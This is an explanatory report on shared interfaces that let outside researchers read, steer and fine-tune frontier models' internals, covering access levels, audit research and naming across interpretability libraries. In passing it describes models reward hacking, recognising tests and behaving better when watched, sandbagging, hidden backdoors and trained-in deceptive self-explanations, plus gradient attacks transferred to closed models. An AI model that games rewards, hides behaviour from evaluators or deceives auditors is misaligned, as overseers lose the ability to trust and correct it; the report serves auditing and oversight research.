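# Standardized Research Interfaces to the Internals of Frontier AI Models

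## What is a shared research interface to a model's internals?

A research interface is a defined set of calls that lets a researcher inspect, change or train an AI model, even one that someone else is running. An ordinary chat service takes in text and returns text, while a research interface also gives controlled access to the numbers the model computes in between. The interface would be shared if several developers supported the same calls, and one experiment could then run on all of their models.

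Suppose a researcher studies reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward for a task by taking a shortcut, such as copying the answer key. She works on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and finds a pattern in its internal numbers that appears when it cheats. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a similar signal. Goodfire, a company that specialises in studying models' internals, used the signal to build detectors, which caught cheating that a second model had missed when it read the first model's written reasoning.

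Now she wants to look for her pattern in closed-weight models from three developers, who don't release the parameters. Today she can send each model coding tasks and count how often it cheats, but she can't examine its internals. To do that, she has to persuade staff at each company to run the test for her, or negotiate three separate visits and rewrite her code for three sets of in-house tools. If no company agrees, she will have evidence of the pattern in only one open model.

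With a shared interface, she would write the experiment once and send it to three hosts. Because each model has its own internal coordinates, she would send instructions for finding the pattern rather than the pattern itself: run the model on these 200 honest and 200 cheating snippets of code, subtract the average internal state for one group from the average for the other, then measure how strongly the resulting pattern appears in these test transcripts. Each host would return the measurements without sharing the model's weights.

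### How a transformer turns tokens into an output

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of every possible next token, which may be a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network made of a stack of similar layers. The model's parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model runs.

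*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "The truth is the" with Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers it looks up in a table. The vectors then pass through 32 layers, each with two parts.

The first part, attention, moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, then mixes in information from them according to those weights. This is how the vector for the last word, "the", gains information about "truth". Attention has several heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each token separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to them, and compresses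 the result back to the original length. The entries in the longer list are the neurons that researchers often study.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Each one adds its result to it, and the running total for each token is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after layer ℓ as a plain sum (here without a rescaling step):

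h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h₀ is the token's starting vector, and Attn₁ and MLP₁ are what the two parts of layer 1 added. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can isolate a single component's contribution, or remove it and see what happens.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so if the logit for "truth" is two points higher than the logit for "lie", "truth" is about 7.4 times as probable. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

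### Reading, changing and training

An activation is a number or vector that the model computes while processing an input, so it varies with the prompt. For example, the value of neuron 394 in one layer's MLP at the last word of the prompt is an activation, and so is the whole residual-stream vector at that point.

An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation during a run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set three neurons in a middle layer of Llama to 10 at the last word of "The truth is the", and the model's continuation changed from "truth" to "lie". The experiment showed that these neurons can affect the output, whereas observing them alone would have shown at most a correlation.

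Ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. Some attention heads help a model continue a sequence that has already appeared in the text. To test whether a head does this, a researcher can give the model a passage that contains "Harry Potter" and ends with a second "Harry", set the head's output to zero, and check whether the probability of "Potter" falls.

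Single neurons are often poor units of study because one neuron may respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns across many activations that appear to represent one recognisable concept. Barez and colleagues say that a feature should predict when the concept is present, and that changing the feature should change the related behaviour. Goodfire's reward-hacking signal is a candidate feature. To see what it represented, Goodfire's researchers searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One of the top results was about computers that manufacturers had tuned to do well on speed tests.

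A steering vector is a vector that a researcher adds to a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. If h is the residual stream and v the steering vector, the model continues from h + αv, where α sets the strength of the push. Researchers often compute v by subtracting one group's average activations from another's, as in the imagined recipe above, and Goodfire found its signal this way. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where adding a single direction can make a model more or less likely to turn down a request. They also warn that this direction may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal.

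A sparse autoencoder finds many candidate features at once. It is a small separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The d's are directions that the autoencoder learns, and b is a constant. Training pushes almost all the f's to zero for any given input. A vector of 4,096 numbers might become 40 active entries out of a dictionary of 60,000, and a researcher may find that one is active mainly in text about bridges. Training the autoencoder takes a very large number of the model's activations, so an outsider who can only send and receive text cannot build one for a closed model.

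A gradient shows, for each number in the model, how much a chosen output would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. For example, researchers can use the gradient of the difference between the "truth" and "lie" logits to quickly estimate which neurons matter most to the choice, without changing them one at a time.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of examples. The training program repeatedly computes the gradient of the model's error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. An evaluator who suspects that a model is underperforming on chemistry questions could fine-tune it on a few hundred solved problems. If its scores rise more than such brief training could explain, the model probably already had the skill.

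### Weights, product APIs and research interfaces

People often confuse three ways of giving outsiders access to a model. A developer can publish the weights. It can sell access through an application programming interface (API), a set of calls that lets other people's software use the model. It can also offer a research interface.

| | Published weights | Product API | Research interface |
|---|---|---|---|
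| What the outsider holds | A copy of the model | An account | An account |
| Reading activations | Yes | No | Yes, where the host allows it |
| Intervening during a run | Yes | No | Yes, where the host allows it |
| Training | Yes | Sometimes, on uploaded examples | Possible, through defined calls |
| Who runs the hardware | The outsider | The developer or a cloud company | The host |
| Can the provider withdraw it? | No | Yes | Yes |

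A research interface can be useful even when a model's weights are public. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite a figure of about a terabyte of graphics-processor memory for a model with 530 billion parameters, and few university groups have that much. Their service hosts open-weight models for this reason. The interface would serve a different purpose for closed models, where the obstacle is permission.

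The idea of giving people access to a model without giving them a copy goes back to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). Under structured access, the developer controls how users interact with an AI system, which limits what they can do with it and stops them from escaping those limits by modifying or copying it. Shevlane's early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could reach only through a website and an API. He compared the arrangement to laboratories that screen orders for DNA before printing it.

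Shevlane's argument starts from the fact that software is both information and a tool. People can copy and inspect a file of model weights, and they can also run it on the right computer. Shevlane argued that developers cannot make a dual-use tool safe by withholding selected pieces of the information. Microsoft researchers once released a chatbot without the last piece of code needed to produce text, and users either could do nothing with it or found substitute code online and had a working chatbot. Developers can avoid this problem by letting people use the tool without giving them its files, and they can still change their minds later. This approach, called structured access, grew out of an older idea, structured transparency, which concerns who may know what about a system. Structured access also controls what people can do with the system.

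Research on internals is harder to fit into this scheme than ordinary use is, because activations reveal information about how the model works. Shevlane asked whether outsiders could study specific neurons, or only the activations of whole layers, without learning enough to rebuild the model. He suggested that researchers could upload an analysis tool for the developer to run, or that approved researchers could get deeper access in return for a promise of confidentiality. He also raised the idea of a central hub, a "GitHub for structured access", that would host models from many developers and make standardised decisions about who may do what.

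In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) turned the suggestion into a proposal for a "research API" to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) that are closed. From a review of past studies and interviews with AI researchers, they found that lack of access often limits research, though the access needed varies greatly by field.

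### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

A second set of terms describes how deep the access goes. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a model and observe its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited access to the internals, such as some activations or token log-probabilities. White-box access is full access, including activations, gradients, fine-tuning and, in its complete form, the weights.

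The boundaries between access levels are loose. Both grey-box and white-box access can include activations, so they differ partly in how much they expose, and a product API that returns log-probabilities already provides slightly grey-box access. A research interface can span these levels by offering white-box operations, such as gradients and training steps, without giving researchers the weights.

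Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of frontier models often get only black-box access. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in May that such access is becoming inadequate. A capable model may detect signs that it is being evaluated and behave better than it would in ordinary use, and it may not mention this in its written reasoning.

Developers can already check for that on their own models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), a team at Anthropic, translated activations of Claude Opus 4.6 into English before the model's release. In some cases, they found that the model internally represented the situation as a test but its output gave no hint of this. Anthropic published the training code, along with trained translators for popular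 open models. Outsiders can repeat the method on those models, but not on Claude.

### What frontier developers offer now

A 2024 survey by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that interpretability research has mostly used models well behind the best. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then. Goodfire was able to measure reward hacking in three strong ones, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, and found it in 50 to 96 per cent of runs. But the strongest models remain closed, and *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, pointed out that in late June the public could not buy access to the most powerful ones.

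As of early December 2026, no frontier developers had publicly announced a shared interface to their models' internals. Instead, individual companies have made agreements with chosen evaluators. In October, Anthropic gave the independent evaluator METR the kind of access to internal systems that its employees have (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced on-site work by METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and the research group Transluce.

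The Goodfire part of the programme is the closest to a shared research interface. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its terms, which say that Goodfire's researchers will use the company's own platform to analyse model internals, mainly to benefit OpenAI's staff, and will publish findings as the work goes on. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also judged that the programme as a whole falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise.

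For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers each provided their most capable internal models, the models' raw written reasoning and a good deal of non-public information. This access was deep by past standards, but METR's list of what the companies provided does not include activations or a common set of calls for reading them.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes a standardised "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" that would give evaluators analytical signals without exposing the raw parameters. The paper assumes that developers will not grant access to internals, because this could expose trade secrets. The Goodfire agreement shows that this assumption is too strong, since OpenAI has agreed to let outsiders analyse its models' internals, though only a company it selected,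 working on OpenAI's premises.

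## What must the interface let researchers do?

A team working inside a company, as Goodfire has arranged to do at OpenAI, can ask the staff for another tool when an experiment needs one. Researchers using a shared interface can make only the calls its designers included, so the designers need to know in advance what the research requires.

### The 2023 proposal for a research API

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* was an early attempt to find out what access researchers need. In April 2023, Bucknall and Trager gathered AI safety papers that five organisations (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture) had published since 2020, together with papers that cited them. They kept 66 and recorded which models each studied and how the researchers accessed and used them. They also interviewed 12 researchers.

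Of the 37 papers from companies, 26 studied a model that the authors' own organisation had built, but only one of the 18 academic papers did. Ten of the other academic papers used open models, five used an API and two combined several kinds of access. None of the 25 interpretability papers, which try to explain how models work inside, relied on an API alone. That would have been nearly impossible because the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exposed no internals.

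Because Bucknall and Trager started their sample with company papers and expanded from there, it mostly reflects what people do when they already have full access. The interviews were better at showing what outsiders had given up. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that the projects they took on depended on their access. One wanted to study how models keep track of variables, as when a user writes "let X denote sunflowers" and then refers to X. GPT-4 did this easily, but the open models of the time struggled, and the researcher wondered whether the mechanism was worth studying in models that could barely do the task.

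Bucknall and Trager sorted the kinds of access into five groups:

| Group | What it includes | Research that leans on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Automated prompting, token probabilities, choice of sampling algorithm | Evaluation; robustness (resistance to attacks and unusual inputs) |
| Fine-tuning | Training on supplied examples, with a custom measure of error, or by reinforcement learning | Alignment (making models do what people want); robustness |
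| Inspecting | Reading parameters, activations, gradients and the residual stream | Interpretability; robustness, for gradients |
| Modifying | Changing parameters, activations or the residual stream | Interpretability |
| Meta | Training data, snapshots from training, families of related models, facts about architecture | Alignment; evaluation |

An interface can treat inspecting and modifying a model's internals as separate permissions, so a host can let researchers compute with values it doesn't show them. For example, a researcher can set an attention head's output to zero without learning what it was, or train a classifier on activations without seeing their exact values.

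The "research API" they recommended had five features beyond ordinary sampling: more information about the model, token scores with a choice of sampling algorithm, stable versions, fine-tuning, and families of related models. Researchers needed the information because a wrong guess about the model could invalidate a result. One researcher published an explanation of a model's odd behaviour that assumed the company had trained it with human feedback, and later learned that the company hadn't.

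Bucknall and Trager left reading and changing activations off the list because internals are sensitive and the methods that use them were immature. Their interviewees largely agreed that the methods were immature. One was fairly confident that no interpretability research was advanced enough to support firm claims about safety, and another said that interpretability needed "full code access to the model in some complicated way". But only two of the twelve interviewees worked on interpretability, so their views were weak evidence about what the field would need.

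The argument from immaturity has weakened since then, because Anthropic has translated a frontier model's activations into English before releasing the model. Later work has filled in much of what the 2023 list lacked. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built a service that runs interventions remotely on open models, and Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker does the same for training steps. The five original features remain necessary, since a pattern found in one version of a model is hard to check if the host has replaced that version without notice.

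### Whether auditors need the internals

Three months after the research API proposal, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) made the case for including internals. It argues that an auditor who can only send prompts can prove that a failure exists by finding a prompt that triggers it, but can't prove that no such prompt exists, because there are too many to try. A model might have a backdoor, a secret phrase that switches on harmful behaviour, and pass every test that lacks the phrase. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because its explanations often don't match the computation behind its answers.

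Access to internals gives the auditor other ways to search for failures. Gradients show which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a failure, so the auditor doesn't have to guess. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a gradient method on an open model and trying the resulting prompts on the closed ones. Fine-tuning can bring out dangerous skills that safety training has only hidden.

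Internals might also provide evidence that a problem is absent. For example, an auditor might worry that a model panders to users' politics. If no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence against pandering than any number of replies that showed none. The strength of this evidence would still depend on the classifiers, which may have been too weak or applied to the wrong activations.

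Casper and colleagues also described "de facto white-box access", in which auditors can run any process on the model but can't copy its parameters. They say it supports every attack, interpretability method and fine-tuning test that full access does. A complete research interface would provide this kind of access.

In a conceptual reply, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argued that auditors should have at least black-box access, because a system's answer to a query is conclusive evidence about that system, while other kinds of access provide less conclusive evidence. A black-box audit also keeps working when the developer changes the model's design. But Cen and Alur accept that black-box access has blind spots and sometimes needs supplementing, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues mostly about which kind of access to start with.

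The stronger reply comes from an experiment. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator then questioned each model, using one extra tool at a time, and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without using the model's internals. With this tool, a helper model wrote many fragments of text, and the target continued them outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools came next, at 53.2 and 51.6 per cent.

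The tools that used internals did worse. On the models easiest to audit, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model, and steering the models towards honesty cut the overall rate to 22.3 per cent.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied when internals help at all. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model decided whether to break a safety policy, given ten facts such as whether logging was on. The rule used between one and four of those facts. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to explain it falsely, and a third weren't trained to explain it. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest.

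When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they lied or gave no explanation, methods based on gradients raised accuracy by three to five percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and several other tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues express the general point as a bound on how much a tool can improve the best possible accuracy:

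gain ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here Y is the model's decision on a new input X, D is the record of past questions and answers, V is the model's explanation, and W is the tool's output. I measures how much information W adds about Y beyond what X, D and V provide. If the model has already explained its rule truthfully, the tool can add almost nothing.

These results count against the idea that access to internals automatically improves an audit. They are weaker evidence against Casper and colleagues' wider claim, because AuditBench tested neither gradient-guided attacks nor fine-tuning. The test models may also have been easy to audit with black-box methods. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which describes another set of models with planted biases, reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model's outputs mentioned its bias and how often a black-box auditor found it. Models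 whose outputs don't mention their bias are harder to audit and more worrying. The paper recommends judging white-box tools together with ordinary outputs, since an auditor who can read activations can almost certainly also send prompts.

AuditBench adds more calls to the list. Its three best tools all need control over the exact text the model receives, whether to write the start of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or drop the chat format altogether. An ordinary chat window allows none of these, so the interface should offer them alongside any access to internals.

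### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models. It doesn't list what this access includes, though it allows for three standards: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, one for each standard.

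At Access Level 1 (AL1), which is meant to reflect best practice, evaluators can query the model before release, see its raw written reasoning and switch off its safety filters. They also get versions of the model from different stages of training and one without safety training. AL2, the state of the art, adds fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data, log-probabilities, a choice of sampling algorithm and the safety filters' responses. AL3, the more innovative level, adds full access to activations and gradients, and fine-tuning with a custom measure of error.

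Higher levels also give evaluators more information about the company's own tests and safeguards. Evaluators get at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and longer at AL3. In practice they have had much less time; outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example.

Charnock and colleagues' match between levels and standards is an interpretation that depends on what companies do at the time. They placed AL3 beyond the state of the art partly because no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. The work that OpenAI announced with Goodfire in November 2026 begins to change that. If several developers routinely offered activations and gradients, AL3 would become state of the art by the same reasoning, and "appropriate" access would mean more than it does now.

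The levels are too coarse for someone designing an interface. Charnock and colleagues class neuron activations as grey-box access but include them only at AL3, together with gradients. A service that returned only the activations from one layer would go beyond AL2 in one respect but fall far short of AL3.

### The smallest call for each method

A more practical way to specify the interface is to work out the smallest call that each research method needs. One common method is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a concept, such as cheating, from a model's activations. Another is the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the residual stream partway through the model. This gives a rough idea of the token the model would have predicted had it stopped there. A third is activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run into another.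 For example, she might save an activation while the model reads "The capital of France is" and insert it while the model reads "The capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that activation carried the information about the country.

| Method | Smallest call | Is the residual stream at one layer enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Read the residual stream at chosen tokens | Yes |
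| Logit lens | Read the residual stream and apply the model's final step to it | Almost; the host must also apply the final step |
| Activation patching | Save an activation from one run, write it into another and read the logits | Only for patching the whole stream at that layer |
| Steering | Add a vector at chosen tokens while the model writes | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder training | Read the residual stream over hundreds of millions of tokens | Yes |
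| Gradient attribution | Trace a chosen output back through the model and return a score for each token or component | No |
| Fine-tuning | Run training steps on supplied examples, save the result and sample from it | No |

### Would one layer be enough?

Some researchers think the interface could be much simpler than this. In an online discussion of Tinker, one suggested that saving the residual stream and adding to it, even at a single layer, would allow most interpretability work on frontier models. Another said the field has largely stopped patching individual attention heads and now works mainly with the residual stream.

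AuditBench offers some support for this. Each of its five tools that used internals worked at a single layer. The two steering tools and a tool that describes activations in words used layer 40, while the sparse autoencoder and the logit lens used layer 50. So one layer at a time was enough, provided researchers could choose which one. Goodfire also got its reward-hacking signal by averaging activations, without gradients.

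But the tools that need only one layer have not always been the most useful. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, gradient methods were the only white-box tools that reliably helped. A researcher with one-layer access could approximate a gradient by nudging the residual stream in one direction and measuring how the output changed, but each run would test only one direction. For a residual stream of 16,384 numbers, the full gradient at one token would take more than 16,000 runs, whereas a single backward pass computes it exactly. The measured advantage of gradients is small, though, and comes from small models with artificial rules.

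Access to only one layer also makes it hard to tell where in the model something happens. A researcher who reads the residual stream only at layer 50 sees the combined contributions of 50 attention sublayers and 50 MLPs and can't separate them. She could learn that the model represents cheating at layer 50 without learning which component added that information.

Access to one selectable layer is therefore enough for probing, steering and sparse autoencoders, which would make it a reasonable first version of the interface. Gradient attribution and fine-tuning require more access, and Casper and colleagues' case for deeper audits relies heavily on both.

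### Why the experiment should go to the model

The host could in principle send the activations to the researcher and let her do the rest on her own computer. The volume of data makes this impractical. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a residual stream of 16,384 numbers. At two bytes per number, the sizes are:

- one token at one layer: 16,384 × 2 = 32,768 bytes, or about 33 kB
- one token at all 126 layers: about 4.1 MB
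- 1,000 tokens at all layers: about 4.1 GB

Those 1,000 tokens take up roughly 4 kB as plain text, so the activations are about a million times larger than the prompt.

The researcher who wants to compare 200 honest and 200 cheating snippets of code, each 500 tokens long, would have to download about 826 GB to get the activations from all layers. At 100 megabits per second, that would take 18 hours. If the host instead averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other, it only has to return one vector per layer. Those vectors total 4.1 MB and download in a third of a second.

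She can then pick the most promising layer and use that layer's vector as a probe. For each token in a new transcript, the host computes a score s = w · h + b, where h is the residual stream, w is her vector and b is a constant. She uploads 33 kB once and gets back a few bytes per token.

The difference is even greater for training. Training a sparse autoencoder on 500 million residual vectors from one layer would require about 16 TB of activations, while the finished autoencoder, with a dictionary of 60,000 entries, would take up about 4 GB. In full fine-tuning, every step produces a gradient for each of the model's 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the gradients take up 810 GB, as much as the weights.

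Interventions would be slow if the researcher's computer had to work out each change to the activations, because the model would have to stop partway through every token and wait for an answer. With a delay of 50 milliseconds each time, a reply of 1,000 tokens would keep very expensive computers waiting for 50 seconds. Researchers can avoid this by sending the instructions in advance, so that the host can apply them as the model runs.

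The drawback is that researchers often don't know which numbers matter until they have explored the model. Casper and colleagues describe a partial remedy, in which auditors develop their tests on a mock version of the model that they can examine freely, then submit the finished tests to run on the real one. The interface could also let researchers keep activations on the host's machines between calls, so they can investigate a new question without running the model again.

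## How can one interface fit models that are built differently?

Researchers who send instructions to a host have to name the part of the model they want to read or change, and these names differ between model families. Most open-weight models come as code for PyTorch, a software framework that treats a model as a tree of modules, such as layers, attention blocks and MLPs. Each module has a path, like the path to a file on a computer. The paths below are from Transformers, the company Hugging Face's library of code for open models. Layers are numbered from zero, so the sixth layer is number 5.

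| Part | GPT-2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth layer | `transformer.h.5` | `model.layers.5` |
| Its attention | `transformer.h.5.attn` | `model.layers.5.self_attn` |
| Its query weights | a third of `transformer.h.5.attn.c_attn` | `model.layers.5.self_attn.q_proj` |
| Final normalisation | `transformer.ln_f` | `model.norm` |

The models differ in structure as well as in names, as with their query weights. Attention computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. Comparing queries with keys gives the attention weights, which determine how much of each token's value to mix in. GPT-2 computes all three vectors with one large matrix, so a researcher who wants the queries has to split the result into thirds. Llama has a separate matrix for each vector.

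Some models lack parts that others have. Mamba models process text without attention, so they have no attention heads to ablate. A reward model, which developers use in training to grade another model's replies, outputs a score instead of token probabilities. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a library for studying reward models. Building it required replacing much of the existing tooling, because the popular library TransformerLens was designed for models that output token probabilities.

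### Rewriting each model in a common form

TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, originally dealt with these differences by reimplementing the models in a single transformer program with named hook points, where a researcher's code could read or replace a value. To support a new model, a contributor wrote code that rearranged the model's weights to fit this program. The name `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` then referred to the residual stream after the sixth layer in every supported model.

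Rewriting models in a common form made research code very portable, but someone had to do it for every new architecture. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) says that the library covered roughly two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out, and that support for new models lagged behind the field. Any difference between the rewritten model and the original could also introduce a bug.

Comparing the two models' outputs catches only some of these differences. By default, the old TransformerLens also simplified the weights in ways that changed the activations but not the predictions. For example, GPT-2's normalisation step subtracts the average from each residual-stream vector before the next part of the model uses it, so TransformerLens could remove that average earlier without changing the predictions. But a probe computes its score from the vector itself, so a probe trained on the original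 activations could give wrong scores on the changed ones.

In April 2026, TransformerLens stopped recommending that models be rewritten in its own code. Version 3.0 runs the Hugging Face code and gives its parts standard names through an adapter, a short description of where each part sits in a given architecture. It launched with support for 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. A verification suite compares each adapter's outputs with those of the underlying model. TransformerLens also no longer processes the weights unless the user asks it to. The rewritten models still work, but the maintainers plan to remove them in the next major version.

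### Attaching to the original code

A simpler approach is to run the original model and attach functions to its modules, using the names the model's own code gives them. PyTorch has a built-in way to do this, called a forward hook. The researcher attaches a function to a module, and PyTorch calls the function each time that module finishes. The function receives the module's output and can save it or return a changed version for the rest of the model to use.

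Two libraries make this more convenient. With pyvene, the researcher describes the intervention (which component, which tokens, what to change) and the library carries it out. NNsight lets her write ordinary code that refers to values the model hasn't computed yet, and runs each line when the model reaches that point. It can also send the experiment to another machine, which is very important for a shared interface.

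Suppose a researcher wants to make GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B more polite. For each model, she computes a steering vector v from the outputs of layer 5 on 100 polite and 100 rude sentences. She then adds it, with strength a, while the model reads a batch of prompts. In NNsight, with native names, she has to write this twice:

```python
# GPT-2
with gpt2.trace(prompts):
    gpt2.transformer.h[5].output[0][:] += a * v_gpt2

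# Llama 2, with Transformers 4.54 or later
with llama.trace(prompts):
    llama.model.layers[5].output[:] += a * v_llama
```

The paths differ, and only the GPT-2 code has `[0]`. GPT-2's layer returns a bundle of results, and `[0]` picks out the activations. Llama's layer used to do the same, but since version 4.54 of Transformers it has returned the activations directly. If she used `[0]` in the Llama code, it would pick out the first prompt in the batch instead. With eight prompts, she would steer only the first and see no error message. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, says that this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

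Attaching to the original code avoids the risk of an inaccurate copy and works on new models straight away. But nobody has checked that the path a researcher types leads to the quantity she meant, and an update to someone else's library can change what that path returns.

### Adding standard names to the original code

Dumas wrote nnterp, a thin layer on top of NNsight, to fix this. When it loads a model, it looks up the architecture in a table of renaming rules. For GPT-2 these turn `h` into `layers`, `attn` into `self_attn` and `transformer.ln_f` into `ln_final`. It also provides accessors such as `layers_output[5]`, which always return the activations themselves, whatever the original layer returns. The researcher's experiment then needs only one version:

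```python
for model, v in [(gpt2, v_gpt2), (llama, v_llama)]:
    with model.trace(prompts):
        model.steer(layers=5, steering_vector=a * v)
```

Even with shared names, she still has to choose the layer, vector and strength for each model. GPT-2 has 12 layers and Llama 2 7B has 32, so layer 5 is halfway through the first and less than a fifth of the way through the second. The vectors have different lengths (768 and 4,096 numbers), so each model needs its own v. The right strength depends on how large the model's activations usually are. Layers with the same name also may not do the same job in both models.

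Dumas gives nnterp's coverage as more than 50 model variants from 16 architecture families in one place and as 21 families in another. His full list has 26 model classes, and for four of them nnterp could not yet supply attention weights. Each time a model loads, nnterp checks that:

- the outputs have the expected shapes
- attention weights add up to one, if the user has asked for them
- interventions change the model's output
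- skipping layers works as it should

According to Dumas, these checks caught the Transformers 4.54 change on the day it came out. He describes them as sanity checks, not guarantees. For instance, a shape check can't distinguish a vector from just before a normalisation step from one just after it, because both have the same shape.

Another way to test a naming layer is to repeat a known experiment through it. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) did this in *MURANO*, using a framework they built on nnterp. They repeated a study that found a "truth" direction in Llama 2 13B by comparing the model's average activations on true and false statements. Adding this direction while the model read false statements closed 88 per cent of the gap between its judgements of false and true statements, against 85 per cent in the original study. Subtracting it while the model read true statements closed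 98 per cent of the gap, against 97. The accuracy of their probes matched less well, with differences of up to 10.5 percentage points. This is decent evidence that the names refer to the right places in Llama 2 13B, but it doesn't test them in other models.

The existing standard names cover few model components. MURANO's address format can specify a single part of one head. For example, `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` means the query of head 3 in layer 5 at the last token. But MURANO translates only three names between architectures: the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. For anything else, the researcher may have to use the model's native path.

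The naming layers don't agree with one another either. Here are some names for the residual stream after the sixth layer:

| System | Name |
|---|---|
| TransformerLens before 3.0 | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` |
| TransformerLens 3.0 | `blocks.5.hook_out` |
| nnterp | `layers_output[5]` |
| Extraction feature in vLLM | layer 6 |

The last entry is from vLLM, a program for running models quickly. In a model with 36 layers, the output of the last layer is number 36 in vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* but 35 in nnterp. A researcher who switched between the two without noticing the difference would read the wrong layer and still get plausible values.

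### Experts, shared keys and other new parts

Many recent large models are mixtures of experts. In place of one MLP, a layer has many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The layer adds up the chosen experts' outputs, so "the MLP output of layer 5" still makes sense. But an address like "neuron 394 of layer 5's MLP" also needs an expert number, and the model may not have run that expert on the token in question. A researcher studying such a model will probably also want to see the router's choices. Dumas lists access to the router as future work.

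Attention has changed too. In GPT-2, each head has its own keys. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads that each compute their own queries, but every four heads share one of eight sets of keys and values. If a researcher told an interface written for GPT-2 to set "the key of head 20" to zero in Llama, it would accept the instruction but also change heads 21, 22 and 23, which she hadn't intended. Larson describes TransformerLens's support for Mamba models, and for models that mix Mamba-style layers with attention, as rough and at the proof-of-concept stage.

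These changes affect the residual stream least. Nearly all of these designs have one, with a single vector per token after each layer, which is a good reason for a standard to start there.

### Activations that the hardware never stores

Sometimes a quantity has a clear name and meaning, but the computer never stores it. Attention weights are the main example. For a text of 16,000 tokens, the full table of weights has 16,000 × 16,000 = 256 million entries for each head. Storing it would use a lot of memory, and moving it would take longer than the arithmetic.

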